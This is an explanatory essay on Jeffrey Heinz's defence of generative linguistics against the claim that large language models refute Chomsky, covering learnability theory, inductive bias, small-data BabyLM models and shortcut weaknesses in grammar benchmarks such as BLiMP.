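# Jeffrey Heinz's defence of linguistic theory against the claim that language models refute it

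## What did Piantadosi claim, and who is Jeffrey Heinz to answer it?

Jeffrey Heinz is a linguist at Stony Brook University who studies which language patterns a learner can acquire, and from how much data. Since 2023 he and several colleagues have defended generative linguistics, the tradition Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s, against the claim that programs such as ChatGPT have refuted it. Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made that claim in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023). He argues that these programs learned grammar without any of the inborn principles that Chomsky's followers thought necessary, and that linguists should rethink their theories accordingly. In 2026 Heinz argued against the milder view of Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who want language models to inform linguistic theory, not replace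 it.

### What the two sides study

ChatGPT runs on a large language model. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and predicts the next one. Its predictions depend on numerical settings called parameters. In training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the true token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After training on hundreds of billions of tokens, the model can produce text by predicting one token after another, without anyone having entered rules of English grammar.

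Generative linguists try to write down, as explicit rules or constraints, what speakers know that lets them tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In 1957 Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words backwards, an example people in this debate still quote. Both are nonsense, and presumably nobody had ever said either, yet English speakers accept only the first as a sentence. Chomsky concluded that being grammatical is different from being statistically likely. He was wrong to add that any statistical model would rule out both strings equally, since most language models give the first a higher probability. Hao thinks Chomsky was still right on the broader point that a learner needs some way of generalising beyond the sentences it has met.

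Chomsky explains that generalising with Universal Grammar, the inborn part of the human capacity for language, which limits the grammars a child can acquire. The main argument for it, called the poverty of the stimulus, is that children know more about their language than their experience alone could have taught them.

The standard example is the English yes-or-no question. A child who hears "The accordion is out in the rain" and "Is the accordion out in the rain?" could infer either that the first "is" moves to the front or that the "is" of the main clause does. Both rules work for short sentences like this one, but they give different results for "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain". Moving the first "is" produces "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?", which is not English, while moving the main-clause "is" produces the correct question. According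 to the argument, children hear few sentences that show which rule is right but adopt the main-clause rule anyway, so something in them must favour rules about structure over rules about word order.

Hao presents the general argument as Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz formulate it. Children learn their first language either from data alone or with innate help. A learner working from data alone can never learn something for which it lacks crucial evidence. Children do learn such things, so they have innate help. Language models are a proposed counterexample. If a program that starts with no grammar learns to form questions correctly from text alone, then perhaps the data were enough.

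### Piantadosi's case

Piantadosi opens with ordinary ChatGPT output from early 2023. He asked for a short story explaining how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier, and got one about telepathic ants who build a ship and arm it with miniature torpedoes. The plot is silly, but the prose has embedded clauses, correct agreement, pronouns that refer to the right characters and coherence across paragraphs. A web search for the story's opening line found no match. He also gave the program the accordion sentence, and it returned the correct question. He recognised that one sentence is weak evidence and referred readers to more careful experiments. He doubts the puzzle itself too, because which "is" to move is a problem only if speakers build questions out of statements, and he sees no reason to think the model does so.

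Plenty of people were impressed by ChatGPT in 2023 without concluding anything about Chomsky. What gets Piantadosi from fluent text to a refutation is the further claim that a trained language model is a theory of language. He explains this with a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist can put both possibilities into one equation,

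F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²),

where F is the force, r the distance and α an adjustable number. If the measurements fit best with α near 1, the first theory wins; if α comes out near 0, the second does. Fitting the parameter and choosing between the theories are here the same act. A neural network, on this view, does likewise with billions of parameters and a vast space of possible theories, none of which anyone had to write in beforehand. Piantadosi admits that people then have to do a good deal of further work to find out which theory the fitted numbers express. He insists it is in there.

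Piantadosi thinks the theory inside the models does not look like Chomsky's. Engineers did not build in the devices that generative linguists have proposed as part of Universal Grammar, such as principles governing which noun a pronoun may refer to, or limits on which part of a sentence a question word can come from. The models don't separate syntax from meaning. They use probability, which Chomsky had dismissed as useless for studying sentences, and continuous quantities instead of discrete rules. Piantadosi calls their learning architecture "relatively unconstrained" and counts its success as a victory for the view that children could learn language largely from statistics.

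He also complains that generative linguists rarely turn their theories into working programs and so never find out how those theories compare with the alternatives. He points to SyntaxGym, a public collection of grammar tests. A variant of the 2019 model GPT-2 scored nearly 90% on it, but as far as he could tell, no one had entered a grammar from Chomsky's current framework.

Piantadosi's paper is a polemic, and near the end he calls the models' success "humiliating" for a subfield that had spent decades deriding the tools behind it. But he acknowledges that the models train on at least a few thousand times as much language as a child receives. He calls this probably their most important limitation as models of how children learn, though he predicts that small changes in design will overcome it. He credits Chomsky with establishing that mental structure is real, with treating children as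 creators of language, and with prompting linguists to discover whole classes of revealing sentences. He also expects that models which handle pronouns correctly contain something similar to Chomsky's principles for them, but he denies that the principles had to be innate or that they take the form generative linguists gave them.

### Heinz before ChatGPT

Most of the examples above come from syntax, but Heinz specialises in phonology, the study of sound patterns, and also works on the mathematics of learning. According to Stony Brook University's *Jeffrey Heinz*, he received his doctorate in linguistics from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2007. He then spent ten years at the University of Delaware, where he also held a post in computer science from 2010. Since 2017 he has held a joint appointment at Stony Brook in linguistics and the Institute for Advanced Computational Science.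 The Linguistic Society of America gave him its Early Career Award in 2017 for work leading to "a new computational science of inference and learning" applied to language.

In *Jeffrey Heinz*, Heinz says he studies subclasses of the regular languages, algorithms that learn them, and what they mean for patterns in real languages. A "language" in this sense is a set of strings, and it is regular if a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check whether a string belongs to it. Many sound patterns can be checked by a much simpler machine. For instance, no English word begins with "bn", and a machine can check this by looking only at the first two sounds. If the sound patterns of human languages all fall into some small, well-defined class, a learner that considers only that class has a much easier job than one that considers every conceivable pattern. Someone who has spent a career on this will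 naturally ask what constraints a machine actually had when someone claims it learned language without any.

Heinz was asking this in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. That year the linguist Joe Pater published an article in the journal *Language* that called, in Linzen's (2019) summary, for a closer fusion of linguistics with research on neural networks. Pater also suggested that modern neural networks threatened the case for a rich Universal Grammar. Jonathan Rawski and Heinz replied with "No Free Lunch in Linguistics or Machine Learning". The title alludes to a family of mathematical results showing that no learning method is best for every problem, because whatever makes a learner good at some tasks makes it worse at others. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, the response to Piantadosi by Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), paraphrases a line from that earlier reply: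 "Ignorance of bias does not imply absence of bias." Bias here means whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. Neural networks have such biases even if nobody has worked out what they are.

### The replies of 2023

Jordan Kodner and Sarah Payne were Heinz's colleagues at Stony Brook, and the three published their answer in August 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. They make four points:

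- Children become fluent on a tiny fraction of the language that the models train on, and the models so far show little promise of explaining how.
- Two systems can behave alike and work differently inside, so language models reveal about as much about the human mind as aeroplanes do about how birds fly.
- A scientific theory has to provide an explanation that people can interpret, and a language model provides only predictions.
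- Nobody can judge whether a model matches human ability without a separate theory of what that ability is, and generative linguistics supplies one.

Kodner and colleagues still call the models' performance impressive, and they describe neural networks as the basis of increasingly useful tools in the sciences and elsewhere.

The two papers also differ in what they mean by "generative". Piantadosi means the mainstream Chomskyan frameworks, with their particular principles and devices. Kodner and colleagues defend generative linguistics "broadly construed", and say that the poverty of the stimulus does not depend on any one theory of grammar. That is an easier position to defend. Some of Piantadosi's criticisms, such as his doubts about whether particular proposed universals exist, could be correct without much weakening what Heinz and his co-authors most want to protect.

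Others had responded to Piantadosi before Kodner, Payne and Heinz did. Rawski, this time with Lucie Baumont, wrote a single page accusing him of a logical fallacy. Even if any system that worked as people do would behave as they do, they argued, a system could behave that way and work differently. Milway, in *A Response to Piantadosi (2023)*, objected that one can refute a claim but not an approach, that Piantadosi never explains how ChatGPT forms its questions, and that such a model would learn an "impossible language", one that no child could acquire, just as easily as English. Roni Katzir's reply, "Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition", proposed specific properties that he thinks human languages share. Kodner, Payne and Heinz mainly added the learning theory.

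Piantadosi answered his critics in a postscript, written in the summer of 2023, that addresses all four replies by name. It appears in the published version, Piantadosi (2024), a chapter in a Language Science Press volume honouring the linguist Dan Everett. He responds to the charge of fallacy by saying that very little science is deductive, and that physicists too believe theories because the predictions come out right. He grants Kodner, Payne and Heinz that every learning system has some constraints, but denies that these amount to Universal Grammar. Overall, he thinks the replies mostly missed his main points. He did soften the abstract slightly, from saying in the preprint that the models undermine "virtually every strong claim" for innateness to saying in the chapter that they undermine "strong claims" for it.

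Hao asks why this dispute broke out in 2023, when OpenAI had already demonstrated its text generators in 2019. She answers that the commercial success of ChatGPT, more than any new intellectual result, prompted Piantadosi's paper. That seems right about the timing, and it fits the record on Heinz's side, since the core of the reply had been published four years earlier.

### The exchange of 2026

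The second round took place in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that publishes a controversial "target article" together with commentaries from other researchers and a response from the authors. The target article was Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), which the journal accepted in November 2024 and put online as a manuscript in July 2025. Part of the article is a story about two old friends, a theoretical linguist named Norm and an engineer named Claudette who builds talking machines. Futrell and Mahowald reject both the view that Claudette's machines are irrelevant to linguistics and the view, for which they cite Piantadosi, that the machines make Norm's theories obsolete. Their "third view" is that language models learn real grammatical structure and that linguists can study them as model systems, somewhat as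 biologists study mice, although the models are not a complete theory of language.

Twenty-five commentaries followed, with widely differing views. Philip Resnik accepts language models as tools but not as models of the mind. Chandra Sripada and two co-authors find Futrell and Mahowald too modest, and suggest that the models could explain the creative use of language, which Chomsky considered a mystery. Heinz and Rawski criticise the framing in *You can't be neutral on a moving train*, and accuse Futrell and Mahowald of portraying others as extremists to make themselves look like the reasonable centre.

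In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their response to commentators dated 1 April 2026, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reject the accusation and say that linguistic theory still contains the best available account of what speakers know. Piantadosi would hardly say that, so an argument that defeats him may not defeat them. They and Heinz both want at least one research project, which is to find out which kinds of language these models learn well, which they learn badly, and what that reveals about the models' built-in biases. Futrell and Mahowald recommend this work and list Rawski and Heinz among the commentators whose concerns it would address.

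## Do language models show that language can be learned without built-in constraints?

### The data gap

A child hears far less language than a language model reads. Kodner and colleagues put the most a child meets at about ten million words a year. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 300 billion tokens. Counting a token as roughly a word, that comes to

300,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 30,000

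years of childhood. Ten million is a generous figure, too. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, use an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, which would make GPT-3's training worth between 43,000 and 150,000 years. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, took in 2 trillion tokens, or 200,000 years at the generous rate. OpenAI published no figure for GPT-4, but Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, say that current models typically train on trillions of words.

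Around the age of three, most children know fewer than a thousand words, yet their sentences largely follow the rules of the language around them. So ChatGPT's success shows at most that a machine can learn English grammar from more text than any child will ever encounter. Piantadosi's argument therefore also depends on his prediction that methods for training on small datasets "will inevitably improve". Kodner and colleagues reply that the models already have constraints, and that learning without constraints from a child's amount of data is impossible in principle, like a perpetual motion machine.

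### What the theorems prove

That comparison rests on computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can learn, from what data, and with how much time and memory. A learning problem is defined by the languages the learner must be able to learn, the kinds of data it must cope with, and the resources it may use. A learner solves the problem if it correctly identifies each of those languages from any permitted stream of data. No learner can do this for all computable languages (those whose sentences some program can recognise) from arbitrary representative data in a feasible amount of time. Learning a larger set of languages requires easier data or more resources.

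In a simple example of this trade-off from Heinz's area of research, a learner records only which letters may stand next to each other, counting the edges of the word as neighbours. If the alphabet is "a" and "b", there are nine possible pairs: aa, ab, ba, bb, start–a, start–b, a–end, b–end, and start–end for the empty word. A grammar is a list of permitted pairs, so there are at most 2⁹ = 512 grammars.

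From the word "ab" the learner records the pairs start–a, ab and b–end. From "abab" it adds ba. It now accepts "ababab" and every longer repetition of "ab", which it was not given, because they all consist of the same four pairs. It still rejects "ba" and "aab". The learner can generalise from two words to an infinite language because it has no way to express a limit on the number of repetitions.

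The number of possible grammars is a poor measure of how much the learner has to find out here. A language with 40 sounds has 41 × 41 = 1,681 pairs and therefore 2¹⁶⁸¹ possible grammars, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the learner has to learn at most 1,681 facts.

But suppose the true language consists only of "ab" and "abab". Then the learner is wrong and stays wrong, since every further example will be one of the two words it already knows. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this problem cannot be solved in general by letting the learner consider more languages, such as every finite set of these repetitions as well as the infinite set of all of them. In his setting, the learner receives only positive examples, meaning words that belong to the language, and each word eventually appears. The learner guesses the language after every example and succeeds if it eventually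 settles on the right answer for good. Gold showed that no learner can be guaranteed to succeed on a collection containing all the finite languages and even one infinite one.

A learner that succeeds on every finite set cannot also learn the infinite language containing every repetition of "ab". If it sees only "ab", over and over, it must at some point guess that the language is just "ab". If the stream then mixes in "abab", the learner must eventually guess that the language is those two words. The stream can then add "ababab", and continue this way forever. It will contain every repetition of "ab", so it is a valid presentation of the infinite language, but the learner will change its guess infinitely many times and never settle.

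Piantadosi cites a 2007 paper by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi whose "ideal" learner can learn any computable language from positive examples. Kodner and colleagues point out two limits on this result. The first is that the learner only has to succeed on data from a computable random process. Gold's proof depends on a stream of examples designed to make the learner fail, so a learner that never faces such streams can learn more. In the same paper, Gold proved that the computable languages become learnable if a certain kind of computable function generates the examples, roughly because the learner can work through a list of possible generating programs and keep the first one that fits.

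Second, the ideal learner makes calculations that no computer can carry out. Gold's version avoids this, but it has to work through a list of all candidate programs, which would take hopelessly long. Chater and Vitányi themselves left open how quickly a learner with limited data could become good enough to get by, so their result doesn't explain how a child could learn a language from thirty million words.

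So Kodner and colleagues are right that every successful learner has some bias. Piantadosi had suggested that engineers might build in new architectural principles or the cognitive limitations of human learners, and Kodner and colleagues also ask what these would be "if not some form of the Universal Grammar". A limited memory would be one answer, which restricts mental arithmetic as well as the grammars a child can acquire. The learner of adjacent pairs isn't specific to language either, since it could equally well learn which dance steps may follow which. Gold's theorem and the others they cite don't require the constraint to be specific to language.

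Gold also required the learner to succeed on every possible stream of examples. A learner that assumes its examples are a fair sample can learn from what is missing. After seeing ten thousand words, all "ab" or "abab", it can reasonably conclude that "ababab" is not in the language. Kodner and colleagues could fairly call this assumption a restriction on the data, but it helps with learning almost anything.

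Evidence for inborn mechanisms specific to language has to come from observing children. In a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman describe deaf children who grow up without a sign language and invent gesture systems. These systems mark grammatical subjects and distinguish parts of speech, while the gestures of the children's hearing families do so much less or not at all. At a school for the deaf in Nicaragua, successive groups of pupils turned a rudimentary system into a full language by adding structure that the previous group had not used. Children evidently add to their input, and McDermott-Hinman and Feiman cautiously conclude that inborn mechanisms specific to language remain possible.

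### Biases that nobody designed

Rawski and Heinz wrote in 2019 that ignorance of bias does not imply absence of bias. If they are right, engineers can leave out every rule of grammar and still build a language model that prefers some patterns to others.

Kodner and colleagues illustrate this with a 2020 experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni, who trained several kinds of network on a small dataset that fitted two rules equally well, one based on hierarchical structure and one on linear order. Transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, apparently learned the hierarchical rule, and so did an older design called an LSTM when it had an attention mechanism, which lets a network draw directly on earlier parts of its input. LSTMs without attention learned the linear rule, as did convolutional networks, which scan the input through a small window. Since all the networks had the same data,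 the difference must have come from their designs. Kodner and colleagues add that machine-learning researchers would hardly spend so much time adjusting architectures if they made no difference.

The training objective also matters. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 study in which networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a linear rule. In 2025, other researchers used the same data with a more realistic objective, and their models learned the hierarchical rule.

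The two sides now agree that learning language requires some bias. Futrell and Mahowald think it makes no sense to ask what data alone can teach, just as nobody can work out how close a runner will get to the finish without knowing where the runner started. They disagree with Heinz about what kind of bias is needed.

### Hard limits or soft preferences?

For decades, statisticians generally held that a learner able to express too many hypotheses will memorise its training data, including accidental patterns, and do badly on new data. Neural networks behave this way up to a point. As researchers make a network more flexible, its errors on unseen data first fall, then rise as it begins to memorise. In the late 2010s, researchers found that the errors fall again if the network grows well past the size at which it can memorise all its training data, a pattern they call double descent.

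Futrell and Mahowald take it to show that linguists, like statisticians, had confused how much a learner can express with what it prefers. A hard constraint rules out a hypothesis, while a soft one only makes it less favoured. In the toy example, a learner with soft constraints could represent the language containing only "ab" and "abab". It might at first favour endless repetition, then abandon that hypothesis if longer words kept failing to appear. Large networks can represent many bad hypotheses, but their training leads them towards simple ones.

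This matters for linguistics because the old argument was that learners must have restrictions, and that these might also explain why human languages vary only within limits. If learners can do without hard restrictions, linguists may still propose them, but can no longer say that learning would be impossible without them.

Heinz and Rawski argue that the supposedly soft biases depend on assumptions that are themselves hidden "hard" biases. Futrell and Mahowald rely on a 2025 paper by Andrew Gordon Wilson. Heinz and Rawski object that its mathematics assumes a fixed class of computable hypotheses, a fixed measure of simplicity tied to the architecture, examples drawn independently from a single source, and a cap on how much any one error can count. A preference for simplicity helps only where the truth is simple by the chosen measure, and Heinz and Rawski complain that Futrell and Mahowald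 never show formally that this holds for language.

Heinz and Rawski treat "domain-general" the same way. Futrell and Mahowald had proposed two general preferences that might suit networks to language. The first is for patterns in which words that predict each other stand close together. The second is for rules whose output does not flip with every small change in the input. According to Heinz and Rawski, both preferences depend on the particular model and task, so they are just another kind of "domain-specific" bias.

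In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald say that this usage makes the terms trivial. No learner can consider uncomputable hypotheses, so every learner has a hard constraint in that sense. The surprising discovery was that the outer limits of a network's hypothesis space matter less than the preferences inside it. If "domain-specific" means "dependent on the architecture", every learner is domain-specific. In the usual sense, networks are domain-general because their biases do not confine them to language. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the soft biases children need may be innate and even specific to language.

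I would side mostly with Futrell and Mahowald here.

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument was interesting because it was about language in particular, and a definition that makes every bias domain-specific removes that focus. The assumptions Heinz and Rawski list are real, and they are right that a soft bias is still an assumption about the world. But requiring hypotheses to be computable excludes no grammar that any linguist has proposed, so it can't explain why children who hear "Is the accordion out in the rain?" settle on the main-clause rule, which is the sort of thing Universal Grammar was meant to explain.

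The difference between hard and soft constraints may also matter less in practice than either side suggests. In another of the commentaries, Tom McCoy of Yale University describes a 2020 experiment in which he and his colleagues biased a network toward a generative theory of syllables by first training it on many artificial languages that obeyed the theory. The network could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. It could also learn patterns that the theory rules out, but only with far more data. A child has only a few years to learn a language, so a grammar that requires far too much data is about as unavailable to the child as an impossible one.

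McCoy's result also bears on Futrell and Mahowald's claim that there is "no evidence" that linguistic structure is the main thing missing from models that need so much data. They note that networks built to compute over sentence structure learn somewhat more efficiently but remain far from closing the gap with children. McCoy's 200-fold saving is much larger, though it comes from artificial syllables rather than English. One alternative they suggest is the Tolerance Principle, a proposal about how many exceptions a learner will accept before abandoning a rule. They class it as domain-general, and the researchers they cite for it include Kodner and Payne, Heinz's co-authors from 2023.

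### Small models since 2023

Kodner and colleagues also disputed Piantadosi's view that good models trained on little data were inevitable, calling them "anything but". They argued that language technology had advanced for forty years by using more data, and that only a paradigm shift would get leading researchers to work with less. They mentioned the BabyLM Challenge, then about to hold its first round, as one of several efforts that had not changed the field's course.

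BabyLM entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers equate the smaller amount with what a child hears in the first two to five years of life, and the larger, which is rounded up, with what a child hears by the age of 12. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. BLiMP has flaws that a model can exploit, but its scores can be compared across years. The scores below come from Warstadt and colleagues and Bazin and colleagues.

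| Model | Year | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, the organisers' best baseline | 2023 | 10 million words | 0.63 |
| OPT-125M, the organisers' best baseline | 2023 | 100 million words | 0.75 |
| ELC-BERT | 2023 | 10 million words | 0.80 |
| ELC-BERT | 2023 | 100 million words | 0.85 |
| GPT-BERT | 2024 | 10 million words | 0.81 |
| GPT-BERT | 2024 | 100 million words | 0.86 |
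| Llama 2 | 2023 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 |
| Individual people | – | – | about 0.9 |

The forecast was too pessimistic on this test. Within months, ELC-BERT slightly outscored a model trained on about 20,000 times as much text. Kodner and colleagues were more accurate about who would do this kind of work. All the entrants in 2023 came from universities or independent research institutions, while commercial developers went on training with trillions of words. Progress has also been slow since the first jump. Another 2023 entry, BootBERT, had already reached 0.86 with 100 million words, and the 2025 winners did not beat GPT-BERT. The 2026 round adds a track for models of English, Dutch and Chinese.

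The comparison with children favours the models in several ways. Most of the models train on the same text repeatedly, and one that goes through 100 million words ten times has processed a billion. The organisers set no limit on the number of passes in the first two rounds and have allowed up to ten since. Only 5% of the 2023 training text was speech addressed to children. Kodner and colleagues noted that English-speaking children use much of the grammar in these tests by age three or four, after hearing about a third as many words as the larger training set contains.

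Models do much worse on harder tests. PoSH-Bench (2026) focuses on the constructions that linguists cite in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. A version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on it and hardly beat chance on forming questions. Training on 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues report a similar failure in a 2023 study, in which models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not adopt the hierarchical rule for questions. They also find that models do about equally well on BLiMP whether they train on such transcripts or on Wikipedia, and suspect that children and models learn in different ways.

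Warstadt and colleagues directly tested whether the models tended to follow grammatical or superficial rules. They trained each model to sort sentences using examples that fitted both a superficial rule, such as "contains the word *the*", and a grammatical one, such as "contains an adjective", then tested it on sentences where the rules disagreed. A score of 1 means the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always followed the superficial one. ELC-BERT, trained on 100 million words, scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. According to Bazin and colleagues, most of the other entries tended to follow the superficial rule.

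These results fit the learning theory in one respect. OPT-125M and ELC-BERT had the same 10 million words available but scored 0.63 and 0.80, so the improvement came from design and training, that is, from better biases. But ELC-BERT's designers added no grammar. They let each layer of the network draw on all the layers before it, and trained the network to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. This supports Futrell and Mahowald's view that general-purpose improvements can provide much of what a model needs to learn language. Whether they can provide all of it is still open. Bazin and colleagues conclude that results from small models neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor show that learners need a bias specific to language. The models remain weakest on questions like the one about the accordion, which are the kind that first prompted the argument.

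## Does a high score show human-like grammar or understanding?

ELC-BERT's score of 0.85 on BLiMP is evidence about grammar only if a model needs grammar to get the answers right. Kodner, Payne and Heinz looked through the test sentences and found that a model can often get them right without it.

### Why testers use pairs

The probability a language model gives a string is the product of the probabilities it gives each successive word, and it is a poor guide to whether the string is grammatical. In Futrell and Mahowald's example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The first string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

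The two sentences in a minimal pair differ mainly in grammar. For example, a tester compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Everything before the verb is the same in both versions, so an unlikely topic or a rare noun can't explain the result. In one such test, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability for every plural subject and for 79% of singular ones. People producing verbs for sentences like these were right 85% of the time.

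BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. A program generated the sentences from templates, so the pairs in each set have much the same structure. The paper that introduced the test, *BLiMP* (2019), presents models' scores as indirect evidence on whether people need innate knowledge to learn a given part of grammar.

### Shortcuts in BLiMP

In two-thirds of BLiMP's subject-verb agreement items, Kodner and colleagues found, the subject stands right next to the verb, as in "Most legislatures haven't disliked children". A model can get these right just by knowing which pairs of words are common. The remaining third have another noun in between:

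"A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes."

The verb has to agree with "niece". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "senators", would produce "haven't", so the item does catch that mistake. But a model that matched the verb to the first noun in the sentence would get it right. The same is true of every agreement item in BLiMP, so a model could get full marks on them by using a rule about word order that isn't the rule of English.

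Better items are not hard to write. In "During the debates, the niece of the senators hasn't spoken", the first noun is "debates" and the noun nearest the verb is "senators". Both are plural, so a word-order rule that matches the verb to either one wrongly gives "haven't". A model has to identify "niece" as the main noun of the subject to get "hasn't".

Some of the sets on reflexive pronouns, such as "herself", have the same problem or a worse one. GPT-2 scores 100% on one set, but so would the leftmost-noun rule. In another, a model could find the grammatical sentence almost every time by checking whether the verb after the pronoun ends in "-ing". It would miss only 13 faulty items, in which the supposedly correct sentence and the incorrect one are the same ungrammatical sentence, such as "Leslie imagined herself skated around the hospital".

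Kodner and three linguists at the University of Pennsylvania also tested how well such shortcuts could score. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023), they wrote a simple rule about word order or particular words for each set. The rules scored 84.35% on BLiMP, about the same as Llama 2 and ELC-BERT. They scored 93.97% on Zorro, a similar test with a smaller vocabulary, where the rule "choose the sentence whose third-last word is *the*" gets every answer right in one set.

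This shows that the tests are weak, but not that the models used shortcuts. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues could look at the answers and write a different rule for each set. A language model is normally tested on BLiMP without having trained on it, so it can only use shortcuts it has already learned from ordinary text. It might well learn "agree with the leftmost noun", which works for many English sentences. It is much harder to see how it would learn to favour sentences whose third-last word is "the". Kodner and colleagues compare the models to networks that seemed to detect skin cancer but were responding to rulers and ink marks in the photographs, but those networks had trained on the task that contained the flaw.

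A fairer comparison is with a simple model trained on the same text. A 5-gram model counts short sequences and predicts each word from the previous four. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two, one on words and one on parts of speech, using the same transcripts of speech to children as a small transformer called BabyBERTa. At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets. But BabyBERTa averaged 79%, against 63% for the better 5-gram model, so it had learned something that counting short sequences does not capture.

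They recommend testing models on sentences that linguists wrote by hand. Their collection has 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, with eight examples of each type that share a structure but differ in some words. People rated the eight examples similarly, with an average standard deviation of 0.288 on a standardised scale. The neural models' scores varied more, from 0.451 to 0.554, as would be expected if the models responded to individual words as well as structure. But under one scoring method, the closest result to people's, 0.331, came from a model that counts three-word sequences, which nobody thinks has a human grammar.

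In "Evaluating the existence proof", a chapter in *Artificial Knowledge of Language* (ed. Mendívil-Giró, 2026), the four again compare BabyBERTa with 5-gram models and hand-written rules.

### Minimal pairs for artificial languages

Heinz has studied the same problem with artificial languages, where researchers know the right answer exactly. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, presents a benchmark of 1,800 regular languages in 16 classes, which differ in the kind of rule that defines them. Some languages forbid certain letters from standing next to each other, some forbid one letter anywhere after another, and some require an even number of "a"s.

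The researchers trained four kinds of network (a transformer, an LSTM, a GRU and a simple recurrent network) to tell strings that belonged to a language from strings that didn't. For each of 1,800 languages, they trained each kind on three sizes of training set, from 1,000 to 100,000 strings, which produced 21,600 trained networks. They gave each network four tests, for a total of 86,400 scores.

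Two of the tests used random strings. The other two used minimal pairs, in which each string in the language was matched with one outside it that differed by one letter added, removed or changed. Guessing would score 50%.

| Length of test strings | Random strings | Strings one edit apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 letters, as in training | 94.4% | 78.1% |
| 31 to 50 letters | 88.8% | 73.4% |

A test on random strings can be too easy. For example, if a language forbids "aa", random strings that break the rule tend to contain more "a"s than strings that obey it, so a network that roughly counts "a"s will beat chance without learning the rule. Counting helps much less when the good and bad strings in a test differ by only one letter.

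The result supports the complaint about BLiMP as a general warning about easy tests, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because these networks were small, learned from labelled examples and were not trained on any human language. Their success also depended heavily on their design. For one language, whose strings must contain an even number of "a"s, the GRU scored 99.96% on the long one-edit test after training on only 1,000 strings. The transformer scored 80.92%, and the other two networks did no better than chance. So some networks can learn an exact rule from few examples, at least in this case.

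### Clocks and cheats

Even if a model passes a test that has no shortcuts, it may not work the way people do, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Kodner and colleagues borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin (2023) of two clocks, one digital and one analogue, that look identical from outside. Someone who had opened only the digital clock would be wrong to conclude that the other was digital too. Kodner and colleagues also repeat an example that Rosa Cao of Stanford put to Piantadosi in a public discussion, in which two students pass an exam, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating.

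The cheat doesn't know the subject and will probably fail another exam, whereas both clocks do tell the time. A model that relied on the leftmost noun would be like the cheat, and better test sentences would expose it. A model with a real but non-human command of grammar would be like one of the clocks. Its correct answers would never show that its grammar differed from a human's, so researchers would have to study its errors or its internal workings.

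Researchers disagree about what a model's success can prove. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argued in 2022 that successes are more informative than failures. If a model with no advantage over a child learns some part of grammar, then such learning is possible, while a failure may just mean that the model was badly designed. Kodner and colleagues argue that failures are more informative. Following Guest and Martin, they reason that a model that works like the human mind should behave like people. A model that doesn't is therefore not a good model of the mind, but one that does may still work differently. They accept that a failure counts only against that model as it was trained.

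The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Warstadt and Bowman want to know whether a learner can do without certain built-in knowledge, so the learner's mechanism needn't be human. An aeroplane proves that something can fly without flapping, even though it is a poor guide to how birds fly. Multiple realizability therefore doesn't defeat the existence proof, but the proof can fail if models can pass the test using shortcuts.

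Failures are also less decisive than Kodner and colleagues suggest. People produced the wrong verb 15% of the time in the agreement experiment, but nobody concludes that they don't know English agreement. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, say researchers often fail to make the same allowance for models. They call this "auxiliary oversight", which means missing a competence because another factor impaired performance.

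### Looking inside the models

Kodner and colleagues called in 2023 for better-controlled tests and for studies of models' internal states, though they doubted that either would be conclusive. Futrell and Mahowald now rely on both. They cite a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text in which subjects and verbs were always adjacent. Matching the verb to the noun just before it would have worked throughout that text, but the models had not learned that rule. They favoured "The key to the cabinets is on the table" over the version with "are". However, "key" is also the leftmost noun, so this example doesn't rule out the shortcut in BLiMP.

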